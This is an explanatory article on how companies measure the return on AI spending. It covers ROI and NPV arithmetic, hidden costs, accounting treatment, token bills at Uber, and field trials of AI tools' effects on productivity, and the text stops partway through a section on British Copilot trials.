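# Can companies measure the return on their AI spending? The evidence, and the effects of patience and experimentation

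## What a return on AI spending is and what it takes to measure one

Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from spending, minus its cost, divided by that cost. Companies calculate it for machinery, advertising and software, and since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 many have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). A company may buy monthly licences for chatbots and coding assistants, pay usage fees for models that run inside its own products, and use staff time to choose, connect and check these systems. In return, it hopes for faster or better work, lower costs, or new sales.

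Estimates of the return differ widely. One view is that returns are already visible. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT, a standard measure of operating profit), as the investor Benaich (2026) reports in *AI adoption in 2026*. Another view is that returns are largely absent. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. A third view is that it is too early to tell. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* argues that AI takes time to produce a return that a company can demonstrate in its income figures.

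### ROI, net present value and payback

The formula for ROI is short:

ROI = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs, over a stated period

Suppose a firm has 1,000 office staff, who each cost it $50 an hour. It buys all of them an AI assistant, and each person saves one hour a week.

| Input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Licences: 1,000 people × $30 a month × 12 months | $360,000 a year |
| Time saved: 1,000 people × 1 hour a week × 48 weeks | 48,000 hours a year |
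| Value of that time at $50 an hour | $2,400,000 a year |

If licences are the only cost, ROI over the year is ($2,400,000 − $360,000) ÷ $360,000, or 567%. Later sections vary one input at a time to show how each affects ROI.

The firm is invented, but its inputs are fairly ordinary. In early 2026, generative AI saved time equal to 2.16% of all the hours that employed American adults worked, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from a survey of workers. That is about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use the tools. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the median firm among customers of Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, paid $16.32 per employee per month for AI in October 2026, while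 firms in the top tenth paid $801.

As a ratio, ROI doesn't show how large the gain is or when it arrives, and both matter to whoever approves the spending. A trial that costs $10,000 and brings in $60,000 has an ROI of 500% and leaves the firm $50,000 better off. A programme that costs $1 million and brings in $2 million has an ROI of only 100% but leaves the firm $1 million better off. The ratio is also the same whether the benefits arrive next month or in the last year of the period.

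Net present value (NPV) deals with both. It is an amount of money, and it gives less weight to money that arrives later:

NPV = sum over all years t of (benefits in year t − costs in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the company could have earned by putting the money elsewhere. At a rate of 10%, $1 million that arrives in five years is worth about $621,000 today. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* gives British officials a table of discount factors for the same calculation, and they multiply each year's costs and benefits by that year's factor. If the example firm keeps its licences for three years and counts each year's net gain of $2.04 million at the year's end, the gains add up to $6.12 million and the NPV at 10% is about $5.07 million. A positive NPV means that the spending returns more than the company could have earned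 by putting the money elsewhere at rate r.

The payback period is a cruder measure, the time until cumulative benefits equal cumulative costs. When the whole cost comes at the start and the benefits arrive at a steady rate, the payback period is the cost divided by the benefit per week or month. Suppose the example firm pays $360,000 in advance for a year of licences, and its staff save $50,000 worth of time each working week. The firm recovers its cost in a little over seven weeks. A manager who uses payback has to forecast only as far as the break-even point, which is an advantage when the technology changes quickly. But payback leaves out everything after that point, so a tool that pays back in three months and is obsolete in six looks better than one that pays back in two years and lasts for ten.

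### Five choices behind any figure

To use any of these formulas, somebody has to decide which costs and benefits to count, what to compare them with, over what period, and across which projects. Two analysts who choose differently can look at the same company, make no arithmetic errors, and still disagree, with one reporting a positive return and the other a negative one.

The example firm counts only the licence as a cost, because that is the only cost it gets an invoice for. It leaves out the afternoon employees spend learning the tool and the minutes they spend checking its output. On the benefit side, the firm makes a stronger assumption, that each hour an employee saves is worth $50 to it. This holds if the employee does something equally useful with the hour, or if the firm pays for fewer hours. If neither happens, employees are less hurried but the firm makes no financial gain from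 the time saved.

The comparison is the hardest of the five to get right. A benefit is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is economists' term for what would have happened without the spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing public spending proposals, uses "business as usual" for the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue without the proposal. Officials must keep business as usual on the shortlist, even if it fails to meet their objectives, as a benchmark for the other options.

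Business as usual includes any changes that would have happened without the AI tool. Suppose an insurer's claims team settles 100 claims a week before it gets the tool and 115 a year later. A similar team without the tool goes from 100 to 108 in the same period, perhaps because the insurer simplified its forms. A before-and-after comparison would put the tool's effect at 15 claims a week, but subtracting the second team's gain of eight gives a better estimate of seven. In the running example, the full hour counts as a benefit only if staff would otherwise have had no AI. If some of them were already using a free chatbot, the licence saved them less than an hour.

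Most companies have no second team to compare against, so they ask their staff how much time AI saves. The U.S. Census Bureau did the same for *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), asking people who had used AI at work that week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter put the saving at less than an hour and 31% at one to two hours. These answers are estimates of a counterfactual, but each rests on one person's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

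The measured return also depends on the period covered. The Green Book counts costs and benefits over the whole life of a proposal, from first development to shutdown. A company that looks only at the first year will count most of the set-up costs and perhaps little of the gain. One that looks ten years ahead has to rely on forecasts, which the Treasury warns tend to be too optimistic. It tells officials to correct for this "optimism bias" by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefit. It also separates appraisal, which takes place before approval, from evaluation, which takes place after implementation. The business case a manager writes to get an AI budget approved is an appraisal, so its ROI figure is still a forecast if the company quotes it as a result two years later.

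A company can calculate the return on one AI project or on all of them. If it tried ten uses of AI and kept two, it can truthfully publish the return on those two, leaving out what it spent on the other eight.

A simple test helps to show which of these choices matter most in a given case. The Green Book calls for "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to move before the option stopped being worth the money. In the running example, the time saved could fall from an hour a week to nine minutes before the licence-only ROI reached zero. That is a very wide margin, but the calculation overstates the return because it includes only one cost and counts every saved minute as cash at the full rate.

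### Task, project, company, economy

Researchers look for returns at four levels. Task-level studies measure how long a defined piece of work takes, such as drafting a letter or fixing a bug, and how good the result is. Project-level studies compare the benefits of one deployment, such as the 1,000 licences, with its budget. Company-level studies look at revenue, costs and profit, and studies of a whole economy usually measure output per hour worked. A good result at one level does not establish a good result at the next, for reasons that differ at each step.

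A lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts in half the time has shown a gain only in drafting. If drafting takes up a tenth of the week, this frees at most 5% of the week. The return on the whole project also depends on the cost of licences for colleagues who never open the tool, and on how many tasks it doesn't help with. Finishing a contract faster doesn't bring in money sooner if the client's lawyers take two weeks to read it.

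A project's savings can be hard to detect in company-wide results, mostly because they are small relative to the company. Assuming a 40-hour week, the example firm's 1,000 staff cost $96 million a year, so a saving of $2.4 million is 2.5% of payroll. If the firm's sales are $200 million, the saving equals 1.2% of sales, and losing a single client can change sales by more than that. The gain may be real but impossible to identify in the annual accounts, which also include the effects of every other AI project, including the ones that failed.

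A company's return on AI can overstate or understate the gain to the economy. If an advertising agency uses AI to win a client from a rival, the rival has a matching loss, and national output may not change. But if every agency gets faster and competition forces them all to cut their fees, customers are better off and the economy produces more per hour of work, even if no agency's profit rises. The Green Book directs officials to count such effects, including those on other businesses and households, because it covers costs and benefits to all of British society, whereas a company calculating its own ROI has no reason to include them.

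Even added up across a whole country, time saved on tasks is not the same as higher productivity. A FRED Blog post on the survey of American workers behind the 2.16% figure reports that the share of hours saved had grown from 1.6% to 2.2%, but says only that generative AI could show up in broader productivity statistics in the years ahead. An hour saved raises productivity when someone uses it to produce something or when the employer stops paying for it.

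It is just as unsafe to infer the return on a single AI project from national productivity or company profits. A few projects can be very profitable while national productivity stays flat, and one of them may belong to a company whose profits have not changed.

### Adoption, payment, use and return

Much of what people quote about AI in business concerns how many companies have the technology, not any of these levels. The best-known American figures differ widely even on that.

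The US Census Bureau measures AI adoption by asking a sample of businesses with employees every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. For the period ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% said they had, according to the bureau's results in a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp's AI Index instead counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. Kharazian puts the share of adopters at 56.8% for October 2026.

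Both numbers can be right, because the Census Bureau's sample represents all American employers, most of them small, while Ramp's covers only the businesses in its own transaction data, more than 85,000 by Benaich's account. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's method also misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how intensively businesses use what they have bought. Because the method doesn't measure intensity of use, a subscription that nobody uses still counts in full.

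The measured rate of AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked companies about using AI "in producing goods or services". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. The programmer Willison (2026) plotted the answers before and after the wording changed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Among companies with at least 250 employees, around 12% reported using AI under the old question in September 2025, and around 30% did under the new one by February 2026. Some of that rise may be growth in adoption, but how much is unknown.

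In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau reworded the question again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. Under the new wording, 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), although nobody has shown that the new name caused the uncertainty. The adoption rate barely changed, from 24.6% in the last survey before the rewording to 24.2% in the first after it.

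Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the Census Bureau's survey, finds that 18% of firms were using AI around the start of 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

Firms that have adopted AI often use it only lightly. In the same supplement, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. More than two thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week. A company can therefore be in both the 25.0% and the 56.8% while most of its work remains unchanged.

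Payment records show only part of what an AI deployment costs and nothing about how well it works, so measuring a return takes more data. Benaich advises tying the tool to a defined task and comparing it with the old way of working under similar conditions. The comparison should cover how well and how quickly staff complete the task, how often the result is wrong, how much human review it takes, and what the whole operation costs to run.

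## Counting what AI costs a company

Most AI costs other than licences come out of budgets that also pay for other things. Deloitte's *As AI enters a new phase, CFOs gather useful intelligence*, a briefing for chief financial officers, describes a shift from fixed budgets to pay-as-you-go charges spread across teams and suppliers. Often no single manager sees the whole bill, so whoever calculates the return has to collect the charges and add them up.

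### From the licence to the full cost

The example firm paid $360,000 for licences. The table adds seven other first-year costs, with invented amounts. One is usage charges, which suppliers calculate by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Companies seldom publish how they calculate ROI, so the third column is a judgement. It assumes that a company usually counts what suppliers invoice as AI and overlooks the work of its own salaried staff.

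| Cost | Who pays, and from which budget | In a typical ROI claim? | Example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | IT, or the department that ordered them | Yes | $360,000 |
| Usage charges | IT or engineering | Usually, at the forecast amount | $60,000 |
| Integration with existing systems | IT project budget and engineers' salaries | Contractors yes, salaries less often | $150,000 |
| Data preparation | Data team's salaries, or a contractor | Seldom | $80,000 |
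| Training | Training budget for the course, each department's payroll for the hours | Course fees only | $150,000 |
| Checking output | Each department's payroll | Seldom | $200,000 |
| Security and legal review | Security and legal departments | Seldom | $60,000 |
| Redesign of work | Managers' salaries, or consultants | Seldom | $140,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,200,000** |

The benefits are still $2.4 million, so ROI is now ($2,400,000 − $1,200,000) ÷ $1,200,000, or 100%, down from 567%. To break even, the firm now has to save 30 minutes per person per week, up from nine.

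Staff time accounts for much of the difference. If a firm values an hour saved at $50, it also has to value an hour of training or checking at $50, or it will overstate its return. A three-hour course for 1,000 people therefore costs $150,000 in staff time, even if the trainer is free. Five minutes of checking per person per week adds up to 4,000 hours a year, or $200,000.

A firm can also easily count checking twice. If employees already subtracted checking time when they said the tool saved them an hour, the firm should leave it out of the costs, which lowers the total to $1 million and raises ROI to 140%. The amount of checking varies with the work. In Masters of Scale's *Uber's swerve on gas prices, hotels & a driverless future*, a podcast interview, the host Bob Safian recalls a conversation with Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo. Safian says von Ahn found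 that some expected efficiencies did not appear because staff spent so much time checking and reinforcing the AI's work. Errors that nobody catches cost money later. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, cites a survey by the software analytics company Faros AI in which programmers' productivity and the number of errors in their code both rose.

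The costs of security and reorganisation are harder to assign to one project. AI tools add systems and data flows that attackers can target, and Deloitte advises finance chiefs to increase spending on cyber defence in step with spending on AI. If a company would have strengthened its defences or reorganised anyway, only the extra work due to AI belongs in the project's costs.

A company that builds AI into its products records the costs of running it and developing it in different parts of its accounts. Apple includes server costs for the new Siri AI in the cost of sales of its services business, and AI research in operating expenses (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*). An analyst who looked only at the research budget would miss the cost of answering customers' requests.

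The example firm spends $520,000 on integration, data preparation, training and redesign. If it does this work only once, its second year costs $680,000. ROI for that year alone would be 253%, because that figure excludes the set-up costs.

### Which costs reduce profit at once

Accounting rules govern how companies spread costs over time. Expensing a cost means subtracting all of it from profit in the period when the company receives the goods or services. Capitalising it means recording it as an asset and subtracting it gradually, usually over the asset's useful life, which is called amortisation. Suppose a company pays $600,000 to build an AI application that it will use for three years, starting at the beginning of the first year.

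| | Expensed | Capitalised |
|---|---|---|
| First-year profit before the project's cost | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost charged in the first year | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| **First-year profit** | **$400,000** | **$800,000** |
| Cost charged in each of the next two years | $0 | $200,000 |

The firm pays out the same cash either way. But suppose $300,000 of the first-year profit comes from the application, and a manager calculates ROI using the cost in the income statement. The ROI is −50% if the firm expenses the cost and +50% if it capitalises it. NPV avoids this problem because it uses cash flows, although the accounting treatment can still affect NPV by changing when the firm pays tax.

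American accounting rules have no standard written for AI, as Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) points out, so companies apply older rules on software and research. Many companies outside the United States follow international standards. IAS 38, the IFRS Foundation's standard on intangible assets, is the most relevant to AI spending. The table shows how the two sets of rules treat the most common types of AI spending.

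| Outlay | US rules | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to an AI service that the supplier hosts | Expense | Expense |
| Research and early experiments | Expense | Expense |
| Configuring the supplier's hosted software | May capitalise during the development stage | Usually expense |
| Building software that the company controls | Capitalise once management has committed the money and completion is probable | Capitalise once the project meets six criteria |
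| Training staff | Expense | Expense |

A subscription is an expense because the customer buys access month by month and never controls the software. If the customer pays in advance, it holds a prepayment until the service arrives. Under IAS 38, configuring someone else's software usually creates nothing that the customer controls, so that cost is an expense too, though extra code that the customer owns may qualify as an asset. US rules instead let the customer treat configuration much like developing its own software and spread the cost over the term of the hosting contract.

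Under IAS 38, a company must expense what it spends on a project until the project meets six criteria: the project is technically feasible, the company intends to finish it, it can use or sell the result, it can show how the result will bring in probable benefits, it has the resources to finish, and it can measure the cost reliably. The company cannot move the earlier spending onto the balance sheet if the project later succeeds. Crowe describes the same principle for exploratory work under US rules. A company whose third trial works must therefore leave the cost of the first two in past expenses.

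Tokens are difficult to classify because an agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps) can switch between kinds of work within minutes. It may write code for a new system, a cost the company can capitalise, and then investigate a fault in an old one, a cost it can't. According to Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, a guide to the US rules, the company may capitalise tokens only if it can trace them to development work on a specific qualifying project.

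The accounting also depends on the contract. In one of the guide's examples, a company prepays $1 million for a million credits it expects to use up. In one month it uses 200,000 to build a new system and 150,000 on maintenance and research. It capitalises $200,000, expenses $150,000 and keeps the other $650,000 as a prepayment. In another example, a company pays $1 million for up to 5 billion tokens but expects to use only about 600 million. It would owe the same amount whether it used 400 million or 900 million, so the payment works as a fixed fee for access. The company cannot capitalise a share of that fee, even for tokens it can trace to a new system.

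Managers have a reason to care about the classification because many companies report EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). EBITDA leaves out amortisation, so capitalising the $600,000 application would keep its cost out of that measure in every year. The accounting firm EisnerAmper tells clients that capitalising tokens can significantly improve adjusted EBITDA. Broadcom, a software supplier, warns that a company that replaces programmers, whose wages it used to capitalise, with tokens that it expenses will report lower profit even if the software costs the same to build.

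Companies under the same rules account for software development differently. IASB's *Potential changes to some aspects of the definition and recognition requirements* (2026), a staff paper for the board that sets international standards, reports that a few accountancy firms said larger companies tend to expense all their software development, while smaller ones tend to capitalise as much as possible. In the US, for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, companies will have to resolve any significant uncertainty about new or unproven functions before they capitalise software costs. Crowe notes that this could reduce how much companies capitalise when they set up cloud services.

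A company that buys most of its AI by subscription has little to capitalise, though, because it generally expenses the fees. In the running example, the $150,000 of integration work is probably the only cost the firm could capitalise. It would expense training and redesign immediately, even if the benefits lasted for years. This is one reason economists expect a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises.

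### Why token bills are hard to forecast

A firm that buys 1,000 licences at $30 a month knows its bill in advance. A firm that pays by the token has to forecast several quantities that multiply together. Uber, the ride and delivery company, breaks its spending on AI agents into six of them in Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*:

total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

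A session is one stretch of work with an agent, a turn is one exchange within it, and a request is one call to the model. Because the terms are multiplied together, moderate errors in several of them produce a large error in the total. Suppose the price per token halves over the year, but the example firm's staff run twice as many tasks and each task uses five times as many tokens. Usage charges rise fivefold, from $60,000 to $300,000. If the extra use saves no more time, ROI falls from 100% to 67%.

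Agents use many tokens partly because they resend the conversation so far with each request. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent sends 1,000 on the first step, 2,000 on the second and 10,000 on the tenth. The ten steps total 55,000 tokens, 55 times as many as the first step alone. Stevens Institute of Technology says an agent that tries, reviews and revises its work over ten rounds can use up to 50 times as many tokens as a single pass.

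Suppliers reduce this cost by storing the earlier part of the conversation and charging about a tenth of the normal price to reread it. But engineers at Uber often left a session idle for longer than the default storage time of five minutes, and the company then paid full price to load everything again. Uber now pays more to store the material for an hour, and Medisetty reports that this saves money overall.

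Two requests that look alike can also differ greatly in cost. When Uber's engineers ran database queries through an agent in the standard way, the simplest used 903 tokens, and one that fetched 50 rows from a wide table used 1,431,594. When the agent ran the second query inside a short program that returned only a summary, it used 900 tokens. An average cost per query calculated before that change would have been a poor guide to costs afterward.

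Companies may not spend less on AI as models become cheaper to run. Deloitte reports that the cost of running AI models has dropped 280-fold over two years, but growth in use may outpace the savings. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts that running highly sophisticated models will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, but does not expect AI to become cheaper for businesses. Agents need far more tokens per task, and Gartner expects suppliers to keep part of the savings. Fortune (2026) compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it becomes cheaper because people use so much more of it.

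Customers' spending on AI already shows up in suppliers' revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to AFP's *Anthropic says revenue surged 1100 percent ahead of IPO* (2026). About 20% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI's operating costs constrained them.

A large AI bill can be worth paying. InternetUA cites data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks software teams, in which the developers who used AI most were twice as productive as others but used ten times the resources. If an ordinary user's tokens cost $100 a month, a heavy user's would cost $1,000, and the extra $900 would be a low price for a second developer's worth of output. But the tokens may not have caused the doubling, since the most productive developers may also be the ones who choose to use AI most.

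### Uber's overrun and other disclosed bills

To encourage staff to use AI, Uber ranked teams by usage on an internal leaderboard. In spring 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Accounts of the overrun differ. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, dates the remark to about mid-March, while Mills (2026) dates it to April in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*. Angelo reports that a budget for AI coding tools lasted four months.

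The size of the budget is unknown, which limits what the overrun can show. A company that budgeted too little would run out quickly even if the spending was worthwhile. Angelo reports that Uber spent $951 million on research and development in the first quarter, nearly 17% more than a year earlier, but that figure covers all research and development and does not separate out AI spending.

In an interview with Masters of Scale, Macdonald said he expected Uber's engineering managers to have to weigh spending on tokens against spending on staff. If they could not connect the tokens to useful features for customers, he said, "that trade becomes harder to justify". He allowed that Uber might be shipping more, and that the connection might become clearer over the coming quarters and years. But he complained that he could not tell from figures such as the share of code written with AI how many more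 projects the company had been able to take on. News reports in May turned his conditional remark into a broader claim that AI spending was becoming harder to justify.

Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 per month on each coding tool, with exceptions on request, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 江瀚视野 (2026) in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*. The cap is 50 times the example firm's $30 licence and at least six times the average cost of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which the blog SaaS with Alex, citing Anthropic, puts at $150 to $250 per developer per month. It would therefore mainly affect the heaviest users.

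By August, costs looked more manageable. Weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4 times since February, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April, according to Medisetty. The cost per 1,000 requests was down almost 34% from its peak, measured on a single model so that changes of model did not distort the comparison. Uber had sent simpler work to cheaper models, shortened what agents resend and put a running cost counter on engineers' screens. It had also replaced separate limits for each tool with a shared spending tier, alerts and a requirement that a manager approve any further spending.

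These figures show that Uber gained control over the cost of each request. They do not answer Macdonald's question, because a request is an expense for Uber rather than something its customers receive. Uber now also tracks the cost of each completed code change and code review, along with measures of quality, which comes closer to measuring a return. Medisetty does not publish those costs or the total in dollars.

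Other companies disclose little more. The largest figure in circulation is a $500 million bill for Claude at a firm that had forgotten to set limits for its staff. InternetUA got the figure second-hand, without the firm's name, so nobody can check it. 8x8, which sells communications software to businesses, has gone further than most by comparing its Claude bill with what it saves on other software that Claude can replace. Joel Neeb, 8x8's transformation chief, says in WIRED's *'Pretty Crazy' Token Usage Is Testing Bosses' Bet on AI* that the annualised bill is "well below" the saving, but he declines to give the company's total spending on generative AI. He expects costs to catch up with savings as more employees use Claude for more complicated work.

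## From time saved on tasks to money earned or saved

The example firm's $2.4 million of benefits depends on the assumptions that the tool saves each employee an hour a week and that each hour saved is worth $50 to the firm. Researchers have tested the first kind of assumption many times but seldom the second, even though an error in the second alone can turn the firm's 100% return into a loss.

Time savings are easier to measure than profits because many people do the same task over and over. A company can give a tool to a random half of its staff and compare how much each half finishes. Because the split is random, the half without the tool shows what the other half would have done without it. A company can also introduce the tool in stages, which lets researchers compare workers who have it with similar workers who are still waiting, as CRS's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial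 Intelligence is Changing Work*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains.

### Field experiments in support, programming and office work

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI chat assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports a 34% gain for novices, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports little effect on the most skilled agents. The employer did not choose at random who got the assistant first. The study dates from 2023, so the model behind the assistant is much older than those companies buy now.

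A support centre whose agents handle 14% more issues per hour needs about 12% fewer hours of work for the same number of issues. It can turn those saved hours into money fairly directly, because another customer is often waiting, and if nobody is, the centre can schedule fewer shifts.

An average time saving can hide losses among some workers, though. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, in which an AI assistant cut response times by about 12% among the weakest fifth of support staff but lengthened them by about 9% among the strongest fifth. In the strongest group, the share of customers who got in touch again within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points. A manager who counted only chats would record those repeat contacts as extra output.

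The usual unit of output for programmers is the pull request, a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials in which companies chose at random which developers got GitHub Copilot first. The version tested, from 2022 and 2023, suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed.

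| Company | Developers | Trial | Rise in weekly pull requests among users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | 54% | 43 points |
| **Combined** | | | **26%** | **10 points** |

The 26% estimate is one of the most quoted figures on AI and productivity, but it is imprecise. Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including the patchy data from that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

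The figure also applies only to developers who used Copilot, and 30% to 40% of those with access never tried it. If a company buys a licence for every developer but only 65% use it, a 26% gain in the work each user completes becomes an average gain of 17% per licence. In a later trial, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). AI features cut the time they needed by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error.

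Most office work is harder to count than pull requests, so *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how people spent their time. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word, to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months. Those who received it spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week.

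A firm that pays for every licence should use the 1.3-hour average, because it includes people who hardly opened the tool. Use depended heavily on the employer. Workers at one firm used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average, and workers at another used it in 75%. The choice of participants may also have affected the result. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), most firms kept their highest-priority staff out of the trial, because everyone in it had only an even chance of getting a licence.

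The saving of 1.3 hours is close to the example firm's one hour a week. But the workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations and spent as long in meetings as before, and there was no statistically significant increase in the number of documents they completed. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people could change how they handled their own inbox but needed their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. The trial didn't measure any other work that might have filled the time, so it shows that workers saved time but not how much that time was worth.

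### Coding agents in 2026

None of these trials studied coding agents, which can write and test a whole code change with little supervision. Much of the 2026 evidence on agents comes from company records rather than randomized experiments.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. He chose to measure output by merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the main program. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on tokens. Using records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had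 not changed.

Output per engineer rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use and had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The gain reached about 50% with strict controls for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. A company that ran a six-week trial would probably have seen the 12% gain but missed most of the later increase.

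The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with an effect closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The gain at Microsoft was smaller. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used records on tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. Engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot CLI, an agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They already had older Copilot features, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole. All three researchers work for Microsoft, and they caution that counting merged pull requests is not the same as measuring the value they deliver.

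A company that already has such tools must decide whether a better model is worth paying for. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, and notes that most field experiments instead compare having AI with not having it. He et al. likewise found no clearly larger gain after any of three major model releases, although their records do not show which model each developer used. Their data and Microsoft's both end in April 2026, so neither study covers later models.

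### How people misjudge their own speed

Employees who estimate how much time AI saves them can get even the direction wrong.

Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI saves programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the results for 16 experienced programmers, who worked through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. They described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them faster.

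The trial covered sixteen experts using early-2025 tools, so its results are a poor guide to how fast other people work with newer ones. It is better evidence on how reliable self-reports are, because these programmers knew the code and had just done the tasks, which left them well placed to judge their own speed. The 80% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey who said AI had raised their own productivity were making a vaguer judgement over a longer period.

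METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among the returning programmers and 4% less among the new ones (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

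METR considers even these figures unreliable, and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

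Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. AI then saves 15 hours out of 100. If the programmer submits only those seven tasks to the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

The problem probably affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Cui and colleagues had already run into the same problem when their Microsoft trial ended early because developers in the comparison group wanted Copilot too. People become less willing to work without a tool as they find it more useful, which makes a comparison group harder to find.

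Agents also made time harder to measure, because programmers often turned to another task while an agent worked, and some could no longer say how long either had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, gives speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, though some of its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour high values. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks and better surveys. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and the value of the work separately, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

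### Three British trials of the same assistant

The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot show how much the method of measurement matters. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 civil servants from October to December 2024 and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. If the example firm used that figure, its calculated benefits would rise to $5.2 million and its ROI from 100% to 333%.

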